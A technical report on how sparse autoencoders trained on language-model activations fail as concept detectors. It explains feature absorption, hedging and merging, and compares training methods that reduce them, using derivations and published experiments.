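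The parent latent needs an encoder that fires on $p$ but not on $p + c$. The row $p - c$ does this, scoring 1 on $p$ and 0 on $p + c$. In general, a ReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that such a latent can pick out a set exactly when the smallest convex region around the set does not touch the smallest convex region around everything else. "Parent but not child" meets this condition in the example. Subtracting more children adds more exceptions. For example, the row $p - c_1 - c_2 - c_3$ excludes three perpendicular children.

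Chanin and colleagues checked whether training finds this solution. They generated activations from four perpendicular features, with the parent present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%, and trained an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered all four features perfectly when they occurred independently. But when one of the rarer features occurred only with the parent, its latent took on the parent's direction, and the parent latent stopped firing on those inputs.

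The table compares the two solutions for these frequencies. The values assume decoder directions of length 1.

| Input | Share of inputs | Faithful: parent latent, child latent | Absorbed: parent latent, child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Parent only | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Average L1 cost | | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Recall of the parent latent | | 100% | 80% |

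Of every hundred inputs, 25 contain the parent, and the parent latent fires on 20 of those, so its recall is 20/25, or 80%. Its precision is still 100%, so reading only the texts that activate it would not reveal the five it misses.

Recall falls further with each child that has its own absorbing latent. If twenty words each made up 2% of the tokens that start with S, and each had a latent that absorbed the parent's direction, the general latent would have 60% recall, again with perfect precision.

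Absorption can be partial because real features vary in strength. A latent along $p + c$ always adds the two features in the same ratio, so if the parent is stronger than usual, the parent latent has to fire a little to make up the difference. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent latent had a value of 1.00 when the parent was alone at its usual strength. The value fell to 0.22 when the child was also present, and to zero when the parent's strength also dropped to 0.75. Whether 0.22 counts as detection depends on the threshold. It would be a miss at the cutoff Jedryszek and Crook used for their protein latents, which was 0.6 of the maximum.

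Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy is not strict. When the child feature occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent still fired on inputs containing both features, but at about two-thirds of its normal strength. A BatchTopK dictionary trained on a slightly larger set of artificial features showed clear absorption too.

Sparsity can also push children into the parent's latent, and Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for this opposite case, in which "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into one "fruit" direction. Suppose $k$ children are active and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Using one shared latent instead of $k$ saves $\lambda(k-1)$ but leaves out what distinguishes the children, which adds $\alpha^2 k$ to the reconstruction error if each distinguishing part has size $\alpha$. Sharing is cheaper when

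$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

In their synthetic data, the switch happened within 15% of this value in all 30 settings. A dictionary past that point can still detect fruit but can no longer tell an apple from a pear, so it misses the child concepts, apple and pear.

### What happens on "short"

In Chanin and colleagues' layer-3 dictionary, latent 6510 is a "starts with S" latent that does not fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires instead, and it also responds to variants such as "SHORT".

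That alone does not show absorption, because latent 1085 might have nothing to do with spelling. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the probe's direction as latent 6510 would have.

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses that contribution. They asked the model for the first letter of "short", set one latent at a time to zero, and measured how far the output score for S fell relative to the average score for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5.

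The drop could still have come from another part of latent 1085, such as the part that encodes the word's meaning. To check, they removed from the latent's direction its component along the "starts with S" probe and repeated the test. Setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect, so the model was getting the first letter from the part of latent 1085 that points along the probe.

The low cosine similarity also fits the argument about the sparsity penalty. If the probe gives the parent's direction, a similarity of 0.12 means that the "short" latent's component perpendicular to the parent is about eight times as large as its component along the parent. Adding a small perpendicular component to a much longer vector barely changes its length. When the child is eight times as strong as the parent, absorption therefore avoids about 94% of the penalty for activating the parent latent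 separately, compared with 59% when the two are equally strong. A stronger child can thus let absorption avoid more of the penalty, and it also makes the absorbing latent less similar to the parent.

Adding latent 1085 to the set of "starts with S" latents would in principle restore recall for "short" without losing precision, since "short" always starts with S. But the set would need a latent for every absorbed word. Each adds so little that a k-sparse probe would not select it, and finding them requires the labels that the general latent was meant to replace.

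### How researchers measure absorption

Chanin and colleagues turned this case study into a measurement. For each letter, they first use the k-sparse probe to find the main latent and any split latents. They then collect the tokens on which all of these latents are silent although the linear probe gives the right answer. For each such token, they use a faster approximation of the removal test to see which latent matters most for the spelling. They count the token as absorbed if that latent's cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025 and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. Then:

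$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens with the letter that the linear probe classifies correctly}}$$

The thresholds came from inspecting the data. The cosine threshold only screens out latents clearly unrelated to the probe, and most of the absorbing latents they found had a similarity between 0.05 and 0.15. They judge that any effect threshold from 0.5 to 3.0 would give similar results.

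For tokens that the probe gets right, they expect the rate to underestimate the share that the main latents miss, because it leaves out tokens where several latents share the parent's direction and tokens where the main latent fires weakly. The test also stops working after layer 17 of 26, because by then the model has copied the first letter from the word to the position where it will answer, so removing a latent at the word has little effect.

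The test for splitting can also hide absorption. If an absorbing latent covers a large enough part of the concept, the k-sparse probe will include it among the main latents, and its cases will no longer count as misses. In the toy model, the parent latent alone has an F1 of 0.89, and adding the child latent raises it to 1, far more than the 0.03 increase that defines a split. The absorption rate would therefore be zero even though the parent latent misses a fifth of its cases. This is mostly not a problem for first letters, because one word is a tiny share of all the words with that letter. It is a problem for a small family such as the twelve months, where adding a latent for one missing month always raises F1 by at least 0.04 if the latents are otherwise accurate and each month counts equally.

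Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, use a different measure that works at every layer. It drops the removal test and looks only at how much each latent adds along the probe's direction. Let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents and $A$ that of the absorbing latents. If the probe recognises the letter and the main latents contribute less than the activation itself contains, the token's score is

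$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

Otherwise the score is zero, and the dictionary's score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. A latent that fires at half strength can therefore add to the score. Karvonen and colleagues made this change because manual inspection found many cases of partial absorption and of absorption spread across several latents. In some SAEs, these made up most of the cases.

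The formula allows for a minimum cosine similarity, a minimum contribution and a maximum number of absorbing latents, but the published settings effectively switch all three off. Any latent other than a main one therefore counts if it adds anything along the probe's direction. Suppose the main latent contributes 6 units and forty unrelated latents contribute 0.1 each. The score is 0.4, even though the main latent fired and would have detected the concept. The score measures how a dictionary distributes a direction among its latents, not how often the main latent misses the concept. To evaluate a latent as a classifier, Chanin and colleagues also recommend counting only cases where the main latents don't fire at all.

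### Width, sparsity and frequency

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. These included hundreds of public SAEs, ReLU SAEs that they trained on the small models Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs for Llama. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in sparser ones.

Karvonen and colleagues saw the same pattern with their own measure, across more than 200 SAEs of seven types. As width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got worse for every type, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size. Raising L0 reduced absorption, and ReLU SAEs had the most of it.

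Absorption probably increases with dictionary size because "short" can absorb "starts with S" only if the dictionary has a latent for "short", and a larger dictionary has room for more such specific latents. Using a larger dictionary to get finer concepts can therefore make the general latents less reliable, at least over the sizes tested. Some theory predicts that the general latents return in still larger dictionaries.

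The blogger kubadvorak reports in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* that the first-letter absorption rate fell from 12.7% at an L0 of 22 to 1.0% at an L0 of 445. These figures are for Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Absorption therefore accounts for part of the low recall of very sparse dictionaries, but raising L0 does not fully solve the problem because it lowers precision.

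In the idealised derivation, absorption lowers the training loss at any sparsity penalty above zero, so the derivation does not explain why absorption should depend on L0. Partial absorption suggests that L0 matters when features vary in strength, because turning off the parent latent then makes reconstruction worse. A stronger sparsity penalty makes the gain in sparsity more likely to outweigh that error.

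The frequency of a concept also matters, but the evidence is less clear. In Chanin and colleagues' derivation, the total saving is proportional to how often the parent and child occur together, so absorbing common children saves the most. Common words also seem more likely to have their own latents. If so, absorption would affect common words more than rare ones, and a test that counts every word in the vocabulary once would understate the share of misses in ordinary text. Nobody in these studies measured this directly, but Chanin and colleagues did find that absorption varied widely between letters. Latents for rare letters such as Z had their highest F1 at the lowest L0, while those for other letters did best at an L0 of around 30 to 50.

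### Beyond first letters

Nearly all the evidence on how common absorption is comes from spelling, an unusual task because every word has exactly one first letter and many common words have their own latents. This evidence doesn't establish whether absorption is as common for the concepts that matter for safety monitoring.

In the test closest to the first-letter task, kubadvorak studied the last letters of words. Absorption fell with L0 in the same way as for first letters, but was somewhat more common than for first letters at medium and high L0. The effect is therefore not limited to first letters, though both tests concern spelling.

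kubadvorak then tried whether a word is capitalised, and here the two kinds of measurement disagreed. A version of the projection measure found one dominant absorbing latent in 12% of 130 tokens, compared with 3% when a random direction replaced the probe. On spelling, the same measure gave 53%. The removal test found no absorption at all, in 727 candidate tokens on Gemma 2 2B and 273 on the larger Gemma 2 9B.

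A removal test would also give zero if the model could not do the task or had already moved the information elsewhere. kubadvorak checked for both. Gemma 2 9B identified capitalised words with 91% accuracy, and at the same layer the test detected absorption for spelling at a rate of 4.5%. When kubadvorak made the spelling task harder, which lowered accuracy to about 90%, the test still found absorption in 1.7% to 3.5% of cases.

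kubadvorak concludes that the projection measure over-reports absorption for a concept such as capitalisation, which the dictionary probably spreads over several latents. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. The confidence intervals for 12% and 3% slightly overlap, capitalisation was the only non-spelling property with enough data, and all the dictionaries came from one family. The projection measure in this experiment also required one latent to dominate the others by a factor of three, whereas SAEBench's published settings add up any number of small contributions. On a concept that is spread over many latents, those settings could report even more absorption.

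The removal test also has a weakness, because a low rate may mean that the model is bad at the task and be only weak evidence about the dictionary. For first letters, the test's rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's accuracy on the task rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection measure stayed at about 60%.

Neither result shows that the capitalisation latents have good recall. The removal test examines only tokens that the main latents have already missed, to see whether one other latent took over. If kubadvorak chose candidates in the usual way, all 727 were misses, but this kind of absorption does not explain them.

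Dalili and Mahdavi extended the comparison to families of related concepts in GPT-2. Their own type of dictionary had less absorption than an ordinary SAE with a matched budget, which suggests that ordinary SAEs absorb concepts other than letters. The result does not show how often absorption would affect a concept such as deception.

### Training dictionaries to absorb less

Changing the width or L0 reduces one kind of error only by increasing another, so several groups have instead changed the training objective or the structure of the dictionary.

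Jin and colleagues argue that the problem comes from measuring sparsity on one input at a time. Their method, C²R, adds a penalty computed over a whole batch. It squares each latent's activations across the batch, sums them and takes the square root, then adds the results for pairs of latents with similar decoder directions.

A batch of 100 inputs with the toy model's frequencies shows the difference. Twenty inputs contain only the parent and five contain both features.

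| | Faithful | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary L1 cost | 25 + 5 = 30 | 20 + 5 × 1.41 = 27.1 |
| Sum of the two batch terms | √25 + √5 = 7.24 | √20 + √10 = 7.63 |

The ordinary penalty favours absorption, but the batch terms favour the faithful dictionary. C²R also multiplies the sum by the squared cosine similarity between the two decoder directions. This factor is zero for the faithful pair and 0.5 for the absorbed pair, so the product adds no penalty for unrelated latents.

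The guarantee is conditional. Before that multiplication, the sum in this example is lowest when a third of the parent's direction has moved into the child latent, so minimizing it discourages absorption only beyond that point. At one-third absorption, the parent latent would still fire at two-thirds of its strength, so a ReLU latent would still detect the parent. Jin and colleagues found that their condition held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorbed pairs in trained dictionaries. The exceptions showed only slight absorption.

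On dictionaries with 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, C²R reduced both absorption and splitting compared with an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. It also did better than OrtSAE, an earlier method that penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how the latents fire. Reconstruction did not get worse. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption but reconstructed the activations less well. In further tests on two models with 8 billion parameters, C²R had the lowest absorption.

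A stronger penalty reduced absorption further, but at the highest setting reconstruction began to worsen. Removing the restriction to similar latents also cut absorption sharply, but it damaged reconstruction much more. A low absorption score is therefore easy to get if reconstruction is allowed to suffer, and it means little unless reconstruction is measured too.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. It assigns latents to parents during training and allows a child latent to fire only if its parent fires. If "short" were a child of "starts with S", the "short" latent could not fire unless the parent also fired, which would prevent this form of absorption between them.

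The rule protects only the pairs in the tree. Each latent has one immediate parent, but "short" both starts with S and is an adjective, and neither concept contains the other. If training places the latent for "short" under a latent for adjectives, the "short" latent can still absorb "starts with S".

Forcing a parent latent to fire whenever its child fires does not ensure that the parent represents a broader concept that includes the child's. In one of their dictionaries, Cao and colleagues found a latent for expressions of time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", that also fired weakly whenever a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. Using the time latent to detect expressions of time would therefore produce false positives on political text. To address this, Cao and colleagues also require the parent's decoder direction to help reconstruct the child's concept. They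 encourage this by training each level of the tree, together with the levels above it, to reconstruct the input.

On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and clearly less than TopK SAEs. They also reconstructed activations better than both. Matching Pursuit SAEs, an earlier attempt to learn hierarchies, did worse than TopK on absorption and splitting. The tree's main drawback is that many latents never fire, because a child gets little training when its parent is rarely active. Some parent-child pairs still fail the second requirement.

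Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE replaces single latents with small groups, each spanning several dimensions, and limits the number of active groups instead of active latents. A group counts once toward this limit, however many of its dimensions are used. In the example with $p$ and $c$, a group that spans both directions can represent either $p$ or $p + c$ as one active group, so leaving the parent out no longer improves sparsity.

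In Mistral-7B, eight groups responded to the names of months. Two of them accounted for 67% of the eight groups' activity, and one of those two contained all twelve months in a ring, in calendar order. Groups also had lower absorption than ordinary SAEs on both GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. In the matched comparison on GPT-2, a few coordinates from the groups predicted members of concept families more accurately than a few ordinary latents did, but reconstruction was worse. A group is also harder to use as a detector than a single latent. A group that fires on every month can detect that a text mentions a month, but someone looking for March has to work out which part of the group's range corresponds to March.

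## Merging: how two concepts come to share one latent

A smaller dictionary has less absorption because it has fewer specific latents, but it has a different fault, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. When there are fewer latents than features, some features get no latent of their own, and training mixes pieces of them into the latents of features they tend to occur with. Chanin et al. expect hedging to be normal in SAEs trained on language models, because even very large dictionaries seem to miss features and nearly every feature is somewhat correlated with others.

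### The best single latent

Take two features with perpendicular unit directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, where $f_2$ occurs only together with $f_1$. An input is $f_1$ with probability $a$, $f_1 + f_2$ with probability $b$, and otherwise zero. The dictionary has one latent, whose encoder and decoder share a unit direction $\ell$ at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$:

$$\ell = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$$

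The latent's value on an input $x$ is $\ell \cdot x$, and the reconstruction is $(\ell \cdot x)\,\ell$. The squared error is then $\lVert x \rVert^2 - (\ell \cdot x)^2$, which averages to

$$E(\theta) = a\sin^2\theta + b\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The first term is the harm that tilting does to inputs with $f_1$ alone. The second is the error on inputs with both features. Setting the derivative, $a\sin 2\theta - 2b\cos 2\theta$, to zero gives the best angle:

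$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2b}{a}$$

This angle is zero only if the features never occur together. For a small tilt $\theta$, the harm is about $a\theta^2$ and the benefit is about $2b\theta$, so some tilt gives a net benefit however rare $f_2$ is.

In Chanin and colleagues' experiment, $a$ was 0.20 and $b$ was 0.05. For these values, the formula gives an angle of 13.3 degrees, with $\tan\theta \approx 0.24$, and the average error falls from 0.050 to 0.038. In their trained SAE, the latent's similarity to $f_2$ was about ¼ of its similarity to $f_1$, in both the encoder and the decoder. This is close to the predicted 0.24, even though their SAE included learned offsets and a separate encoder, which the derivation leaves out.

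Raising the sparsity penalty did not remove the mixing. Since $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$, adding some of $f_2$ to the encoder does not make the latent fire on any extra input.

The tilted latent has a value of 0.97 when only $f_1$ is present and 1.20 when both features are. It still detects $f_1$ perfectly, but no latent detects $f_2$. The only trace of $f_2$ is the 0.23 increase in a latent that a person would name after $f_1$.

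That difference is easily lost when features vary in strength. Suppose the strength of $f_1$ varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and we count $f_2$ as present whenever the latent exceeds 1.09, halfway between the two values. This rule would catch 78% of the cases of $f_2$, but more than half of its detections would be false, because $f_1$ alone is four times as common and is sometimes strong enough to push the latent above 1.09.

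The mixture can also be nearly even. If $f_1$ occurs alone on 10% of inputs and with $f_2$ on 30%, the best angle is 40 degrees, so the latent points in nearly the same direction as $f_1 + f_2$.

### Features that are only correlated

When $f_2$ can occur without $f_1$, the learned decoder offset matters, because it adds the same vector to every reconstruction and can supply the average amount of $f_2$. Suppose the latent has a value of 1 whenever $f_1$ is present and 0 otherwise. The best offset along $f_2$ is then $P(f_2 \mid \text{no } f_1)$, and the best amount of $f_2$ to put into the latent's decoder is whatever the offset gets wrong when $f_1$ is present:

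$$P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{no } f_1)$$

This simple rule gives the right sign in all four of Chanin and colleagues' experiments with a single latent.

| Relation of $f_2$ to $f_1$ | $P(f_2 \mid f_1)$ | $P(f_2 \mid \text{no } f_1)$ | Predicted share of $f_2$ | Result in the trained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | No mixing; the offset contains $f_2$ at 0.2 |
| Only occurs with $f_1$ | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | About a quarter |
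| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Positive with a weak sparsity penalty, none with a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative, and a stronger penalty does not help |

If the encoder contains a positive share of $f_2$, an input with $f_2$ alone can make the latent fire, which is a false positive. A strong sparsity penalty removes the mixing in this case because the extra firing increases the penalty.

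A negative share can cause misses. It lowers the latent's value when $f_2$ is active alongside $f_1$, so the latent may not fire on a weak instance of $f_1$. One feature with a share of −0.1 has little effect, but ten of them active at full strength would cancel $f_1$ completely. The sparsity penalty does not discourage negative shares, because they never make the latent fire more often.

With two latents, the SAE recovered both features perfectly in both correlated cases. The shortage of latents therefore causes the merging, and the correlation determines what gets mixed.

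### Measuring hedging in language models

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers cannot compare a sparse autoencoder's latents with them directly. Chanin and colleagues instead look at what happens when a dictionary gets more latents. If an old latent contains part of a feature that had no latent of its own, it should lose that part once a new latent represents the feature.

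They make two copies of a trained SAE and add 64 randomly initialised latents to one of them. They then train both copies further on the same text. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the copies in the decoder direction of old latent $i$, and let $L$ be the number of old latents. The hedging degree is

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert \text{Proj}(\delta_i, \text{new latents}) \rVert - \lVert \text{Proj}(\delta_i, \text{random directions}) \rVert\Big)$$

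where each projection is onto the space that 64 directions span. The measure uses the decoder because absorption by a new latent changes the encoder of the parent latent and leaves its decoder alone.

In dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree was far higher in the small dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the dictionaries grew but did not reach zero in any of them. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than SAEs with an L1 penalty, which fits the finding that a sparsity penalty can suppress positive mixing.

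The trend with size is good evidence for hedging. The small positive values of $h$ in the largest dictionaries are weaker evidence, because random directions are a weak baseline. New latents come to point in the directions where activations vary most, and old latents may drift the same way for reasons unrelated to merging. $h$ also depends on how many latents the researchers add, rising until about 250. It measures how far directions move, so it does not give the share of cases a latent misses.

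Chanin and colleagues also added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent learned to fire on links to CSS stylesheets. Among the old latents, latent 3094 lost the most of the new latent's direction. It fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly to link stylesheets but also to link icons and other files. Before the addition, someone searching for a stylesheet latent might well have found the "rel" latent, which would also have fired on the other kinds of link. This is the most extreme case among thousands of latents, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common merging is.

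### How hedging differs from absorption

Both faults can occur with the same parent and child. Which one appears depends largely on whether the child has a latent.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the loss responsible | Sparsity | Reconstruction |
| Relation between the features | One occurs only with the other | Any correlation |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
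| Effect of a larger dictionary | Worse | Better |
| Parent latent's encoder | Contains a negative amount of the child | Contains a positive amount of the child |
| Parent latent's decoder | Points along the parent | Also contains some of the child |
| Main effect on detection | The parent latent misses the child's cases | The child has no detector |

The last three rows describe a parent and its child. If the features are negatively correlated, the hedged amounts are negative. The encoder row matters most for detection because, when the child is present, absorption lowers the parent latent's value and hedging raises it.

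No dictionary width avoids both absorption and merging. Someone who wants a reliable detector for a general concept would choose a small dictionary to avoid absorption, but that dictionary has no latents for many specific concepts and mixes them into the general ones.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE is an attempt to get general and specific latents from one dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, name it after the Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and training uses several cut-off points $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$. At each one, the first $m$ latents have to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest:

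$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \big(\lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S_m\big)$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty, which BatchTopK versions leave out. The first latents must produce a reasonable reconstruction on their own, so they tend to represent general features, and later latents can add detail.

The toy example of absorption shows why this helps. The parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%. If the inner dictionary contains only the parent latent, and that latent is inactive when the child is present, the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing on those inputs and its error there is 2 instead of 1. Averaged over all inputs, this adds 0.05 to the loss. Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by about $0.08\lambda$ over the two levels, so it lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above about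 0.63, whereas in an ordinary SAE it does so at any positive $\lambda$.

In a toy model with a tree of features, Bussmann and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE's parent latent stopped firing when a child feature was present, while the Matryoshka SAE's parent latent kept firing. They also found absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one fired on female words and names, including "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a latent specific to that name fired instead.

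But an inner dictionary is itself a very small SAE. When it has one latent, exactly the problem derived above applies, and its error is lowest when the parent latent tilts towards the child. Matryoshka training therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging.

Chanin and colleagues try to make absorption and hedging cancel by multiplying the loss at each inner level by a weight $\beta$. When $\beta$ is zero, the SAE is an ordinary one, and absorption puts a negative amount of the child into the parent's encoder. When $\beta$ is high, hedging puts in a positive amount. In a toy model with three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 left almost none of the children in the parent's encoder, positive or negative, so the parent latent's value hardly depended on which children were present.

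The cancellation is less exact when the children differ in frequency. With children present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, the best single weight was 0.17, but the parent latent still showed slight hedging towards the most common child and slight absorption by the rarest. Correcting for all three would require a separate weight for each child.

On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents with five nested levels, reducing the weight by a quarter at each step inwards. These did better than ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on measures of splitting, classification with a few latents, and whether removing latents affects one concept without affecting others. Absorption stayed fairly low. But higher weights did better on another test of removing concepts, and the researchers could not fully explain why two tests of much the same ability gave different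 results.

The best check on whether the compromise yields better detectors uses data with known features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated activations in 768 dimensions from 16,384 hierarchical and correlated features, then trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on them. It scored each latent as a detector of the feature closest to its decoder direction. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1 and the most accurate directions, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time by how well each fits what remains of the activation, showed the reverse. They reconstructed well by exploiting interference between features, without learning the features.

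No type of SAE came close to a perfect score, although every feature was a single direction by construction. The averages also overstate how well the dictionaries recover the full set of features, because they are taken over latents and so leave out any feature that has no latent. The 4,096 latents can match at most a quarter of the features.

### Too few active latents

A dictionary can have a latent for every feature and still merge features if too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated this with five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of inputs, so an average of two were active per input. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other.

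A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. With L0 set to 1.8 and training started from the correct solution, the SAE moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of the shared feature. When the correlations were negative, the latents took on negative amounts of it instead.

The reason is much the same as in the one-latent case. If the limit on active latents excludes the latent for a feature that is present, tilting an active latent towards that feature recovers part of it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove for a simplified TopK SAE that the error removed by a small tilt again grows in proportion to the tilt, while the error added grows only with its square, so the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error.

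They comment that features only need to occur together for this to happen, even if they are uncorrelated, but their experiment found no mixing when the correlation was zero. The results probably differ because the proof has no offsets, while the SAEs in the experiments do, and an offset can supply the average amount of an independent feature. The proof also can't explain the negative mixing in the experiments, because feature strengths are positive and so it produces only positive mixing. The formula with an offset accounts for both signs.

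With 50 features and a true L0 of 11, setting the SAE's L0 to 5 corrupted every latent, while setting it to 18 left many correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with exactly the right directions had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, so in this range they would reject the correct dictionary.

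The damage can also be lasting. Training that began with an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11 still found the right features, but training that began with an L0 of 2 and raised it to 11 did not fully recover.

For detection, negative mixing is probably the more worrying kind, because most pairs of concepts in language rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" latent that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". On an unusual text, such as an essay comparing the two subjects, the latent's value would be lower than it should be.

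### Choosing L0 without labels

If many latents contain a piece of the same common feature, their decoder directions become more alike. Two latents that contain amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of it, and are otherwise perpendicular, have a cosine similarity of $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose training SAEs at several values of L0 and comparing the average similarity over all pairs of the $h$ latents:

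$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(w_i, w_j)\big|$$

where $w_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. The calculation needs no labels. In the toy model with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0.

On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with dictionaries of 32,768 latents, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used 16 latents also did best near an L0 of 200 on the tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250, and note that most public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

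This appears to conflict with the first-letter results, in which the best single latents came from SAEs with an L0 of 25 to 100. The difference may arise because a classifier with 16 latents can use one latent to correct another's false positives, so it can tolerate a higher L0 than a person watching one latent can. The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. In the toy model, it fell from 11 to 7.6 when the SAE had latents for only the 25 most common features. An L0 of 200 may therefore be right for a 16-latent classifier with a dictionary of this size, but not for a single latent used as a detector.

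The measure is better at showing that L0 is too low than at finding the best value. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the curve's lowest point lay somewhere in a long, shallow stretch above an L0 of 200. There may also be no single value that suits every latent. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become purer and others more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

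Hedging degree, by contrast, changed little with L0. It may not capture this kind of mixing, because adding latents to a dictionary does not raise the limit on how many can be active at once.

### One latent for a whole family

Sparsity can also favour one shared latent for several child concepts. This report calls this merging, though Zhang and colleagues call it "absorption" in *HiPACE*.

Suppose an input contains $k$ of the children, each with a distinguishing part of size $\alpha$, and every latent that fires adds a penalty of $\lambda$ to the loss. Sharing one latent then gives a lower loss than using separate latents if $\lambda > \alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. For three active children and $\alpha = 0.5$, the boundary is $\lambda = 0.375$. At a penalty of 0.4, the loss is 1.15 with a shared latent and 1.20 with separate latents. At 0.3, it is 1.05 with a shared latent and 0.90 with separate latents.

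The boundary depends on how many children are active at once. It is $2\alpha^2$ with two and approaches $\alpha^2$ as the number grows. There is no boundary when only one is active, because a single child needs one latent either way. So this pressure can merge fruits that appear together in a recipe, but not concepts that never share an input, such as months in texts that each mention only one.

The comparison is between two extremes, but a trained dictionary can contain both a family latent and latents for some children. Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs in 16 synthetic settings, and in 12 of them the switch came within one step of the predicted active budget. The other four settings had the largest families, and there the SAEs kept a mixture of family and child latents.

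Their evidence from a language model is less direct. On Pythia-160M, they took families of nouns from the dictionary WordNet and measured the gap between how well the SAE's decoder directions matched the family direction and how well they matched the children's directions. The theory predicts a smaller gap for families with a higher boundary. On families set aside for testing, the correlation between boundary height and gap was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11.

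But they had first registered a different measure, based on which latent fired most strongly. It gave a correlation of +0.41, although the theory predicted a clearly negative one. They traced this mainly to an effect of family size, developed the new measure on one set of families, and fixed its definition before testing it on the others. The later result is therefore a fair test of the new measure. It supports the predicted ordering of families but not the location of the boundary, because they didn't know the number of active children and used family size instead.

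High similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions does not rule out hedging. In Chanin and colleagues' account, hedging changes both directions in the same way, so it would produce high similarity. Zhang and colleagues describe hedging as a mismatch between encoder and decoder, and they also argue that it does not explain their results because the relevant latents had a median similarity of 0.94.

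### Large dictionaries can merge features too

A larger dictionary reduces hedging but has room for latents that represent combinations of concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, with two active for each object. With nine latents, the SAE can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one needs to be active at a time. Unlike hedging, this can happen even when colour and shape are completely independent.

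If the three shapes are equally common, the "red triangle" latent has perfect precision for "red" but a recall of only one third. Counting red as present when any of the three red latents fires would restore the recall, as it does for splitting, but this requires finding all three latents.

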